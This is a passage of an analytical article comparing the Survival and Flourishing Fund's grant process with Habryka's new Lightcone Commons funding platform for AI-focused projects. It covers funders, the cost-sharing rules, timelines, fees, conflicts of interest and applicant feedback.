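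SFF's decision to block Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations in 2026 finally persuaded him to build an alternative. He said about 25 organisations had expected the money, and guessed that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million, including one grant of $500,000. The algorithm played no part in the freeze, which hurt applicants who had relied on these grants to get them through the slow main round.

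Habryka knows SFF's process well, but he stands to gain if donors blame its administrators for the faults. He was a recommender in 2021, and an SFF call for applications credits him and Critch with designing the process and software for Speculation Grants. His organisation has received several grants through SFF, and it now earns a 3% fee on money that donors distribute through its own platform. That fee would be $600,000 on $20 million, before any discount for large donors.

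### How Lightcone Commons works

Habryka launched the platform, *Lightcone Commons*, in July 2026. He expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round. His tentative list of funders added up to about $24 million:

- $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave $10 million
- about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, with $10 million planned over the first year if the round went well
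- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors
- about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which both concentrate on AI
- about $300,000 from two individuals

Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can rank projects too, or rank the evaluators they trust. When two funders want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. For example, a funder giving $3 million might want a project to receive $100,000, while another giving $1 million might want it to receive $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder also pays the remaining $50,000.

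Funders can leave at any time before the end. Once everyone has approved the final allocation, funders must send the money within two months. Habryka says he will permanently exclude anyone who doesn't. He advises funders with no trusted evaluator to spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates, or about 50 hours if they want to choose the projects themselves.

Applicants don't need to find their own fiscal sponsor, and evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied. The platform has also imported applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and a site called grantmaking.ai. But Habryka warned that sending money to Russia or India was close to impossible. An applicant in India suggested paying for research under a contract instead of as a grant, and Habryka promised to look into it. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* still included the warning in November.

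Urgent projects can go to direct grantors, who resemble SFF's Speculators. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, $10,000 of that refills the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. Habryka said direct grants would be limited in the first round. He hopes most successful applicants will eventually receive at least part of their money within two weeks of applying.

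He planned no tracks or theme rounds because he thought them too opinionated for neutral infrastructure, but he allowed individual funders to run their own calls for proposals. By November the non-profit Ought was sponsoring one. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applicants to the Epistemics Fund enter the standard round with the same application. SFF, by contrast, requires a separate application for each of its rounds.

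### What the new platform has resolved

The platform's published rules support the SFF recommender's remark that it had "resolved many of these problems" for some complaints and not for others.

| Complaint | SFF's main round in 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Long application | Long form with attachments | Four required sections |
| Hurdle before evaluation | Speculation Grant or a recommender's request | No such requirement |
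| Too much to read | Every recommender skims the pool | Evaluators choose what to read |
| Infrequent rounds | One a year | One every three months, as planned |
| Slow decisions | About five months after the deadline | Under three months in the first round |
| Unpredictable amounts | Funders settle budgets at the end | Funders settle budgets at the end |
| Conflicts of interest | Recusal, at least in 2021 | No rule in the launch post or applicant FAQ |
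| No reasons for rejection | No feedback | No feedback promised |

Habryka shortened the application and reduced the required reading, which are clear improvements for the people who had complained about those burdens. He did so while keeping the S-process, which is good evidence that these faults lay in how SFF ran it.

Applications for the first round closed on August 23, and Habryka aimed to announce grants by October 23. By November 14, Lightcone Commons had listed the grants as decided, so the decisions took at most 83 days. If funders keep to their two-month limit, the money should arrive within about five months of the application deadline. SFF allowed eight months for its main round.

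The frequency of rounds matters even more than their speed. With a deadline every three months and two months of evaluation, an organisation whose need arises at a random time would wait three and a half months on average, and five at most. Under SFF's annual calendar, the average wait is 11 months and the maximum is 17. One commenter still thought that two to five months was slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka answered that only the first round would close to new applications early, so later waits would average about two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds with decisions in two to three weeks. These forecasts are untested because Lightcone Commons has yet to run a second round.

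Continuity should also improve, because evaluators can stay on from round to round and update an existing ranking, which takes less work than starting again with a new panel. But an evaluator may leave after one round, and none has to follow a particular grantee.

Lightcone Commons has published less about conflicts of interest than SFF's critics asked of SFF. Habryka says that the platform doesn't restrict which organisations evaluators may recommend, and that neither evaluators nor funders can block another funder's grant. The confirmed evaluators include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Caleb Parikh, who runs both the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund. Habryka is also an evaluator. Under the published terms, an evaluator could rank their own employer first and collect 2% of the resulting grant, or $20,000 on $1 million. None of the evaluators named here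 is known to have done so, and Habryka may have given them stricter rules in private.

The platform relies on openness between evaluators and funders instead. Funders can read almost all the evaluations before committing money, so an obvious favour to an employer would be risky. This works well for ties that everybody knows about, but less well for a friendship or an old working relationship, which a funder with ten hours to spend would probably never discover. Requiring evaluators to declare their ties beside each recommendation would take little effort and would fit Habryka's preference for disclosure over recusal.

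The 2% fee could also give evaluators more reason to please donors, which Stein-Perlman already worries about. An evaluator who persuades a funder to give them another $1 million to allocate earns another $20,000, whether or not the money does any good. But the fee also pays for work that SFF's recommenders found exhausting, and it may allow evaluators to study applicants properly.

The platform gives rejected applicants little feedback. Evaluators can share a written assessment with everyone on the platform except applicants. They may also publish their funding orders, including how much of each recommendation the round filled, and an applicant listed in one would learn roughly how close it came to being funded. But publication is voluntary, like the informal feedback from SFF's recommenders.

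Applicants also give up some privacy at Lightcone Commons, where anyone who can see an application may show it to outside references or publicly reveal that the organisation applied. SFF limits who may see applicants' materials. The Lightcone Commons rule helps evaluators check claims, but a researcher looking for money to leave a job might prefer SFF's.

The new platform hasn't removed the administrator's discretion either. Habryka selects most of the evaluators, can remove a funder if the group can't agree on a final allocation, and can refuse to send particular grants through his organisation, although funders may then pay them directly. He has promised to use these powers sparingly. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked how Lightcone Infrastructure could anchor the funding system when it often seemed close to bankruptcy. The platform's fee may help Lightcone's finances.

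### SFF's response and Tallinn's money

In his reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, Ethan promised that SFC would use recommenders' feedback to choose the most valuable improvements to its tools and processes, and by November he had published his update on the company's operations. When the next round's rules come out, recommenders will be able to judge whether SFC has kept the promise. The main things to check are whether SFF still asks everyone to skim 200 applications and whether it still describes the job as 30 hours' work.

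The clearest change at SFF since July is the amount of money. Recommendations in the main round totaled $63.64 million, while SFF had planned for $14 million to $28 million. That amount equals about 44% of everything distributed in the rounds from 2019 to 2025.

Tallinn and Moskovitz have so far supported both SFF and Habryka's platform, the latter on a trial basis, and have not made the full switch that Stein-Perlman hoped for. Tallinn's $10 million for Lightcone Commons was a conditional pledge for one round. The other funders on the tentative list had offered over $14 million, more than enough to meet his condition if they stayed. Moskovitz made his later contributions depend on how the first round went.

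The two systems may also share money and people. When SFF's Speculators asked whether they could use their budgets to fund applicants on the new platform, Habryka said there would probably be some allowance for this. Mowshowitz, who has evaluated for both, says Lightcone Commons complements SFF. On December 1, Mowshowitz (2026) offered donors *Giving Tuesday*, an update centred on Lightcone Commons, in place of the third edition of his charity guide, which he hadn't had time to write.
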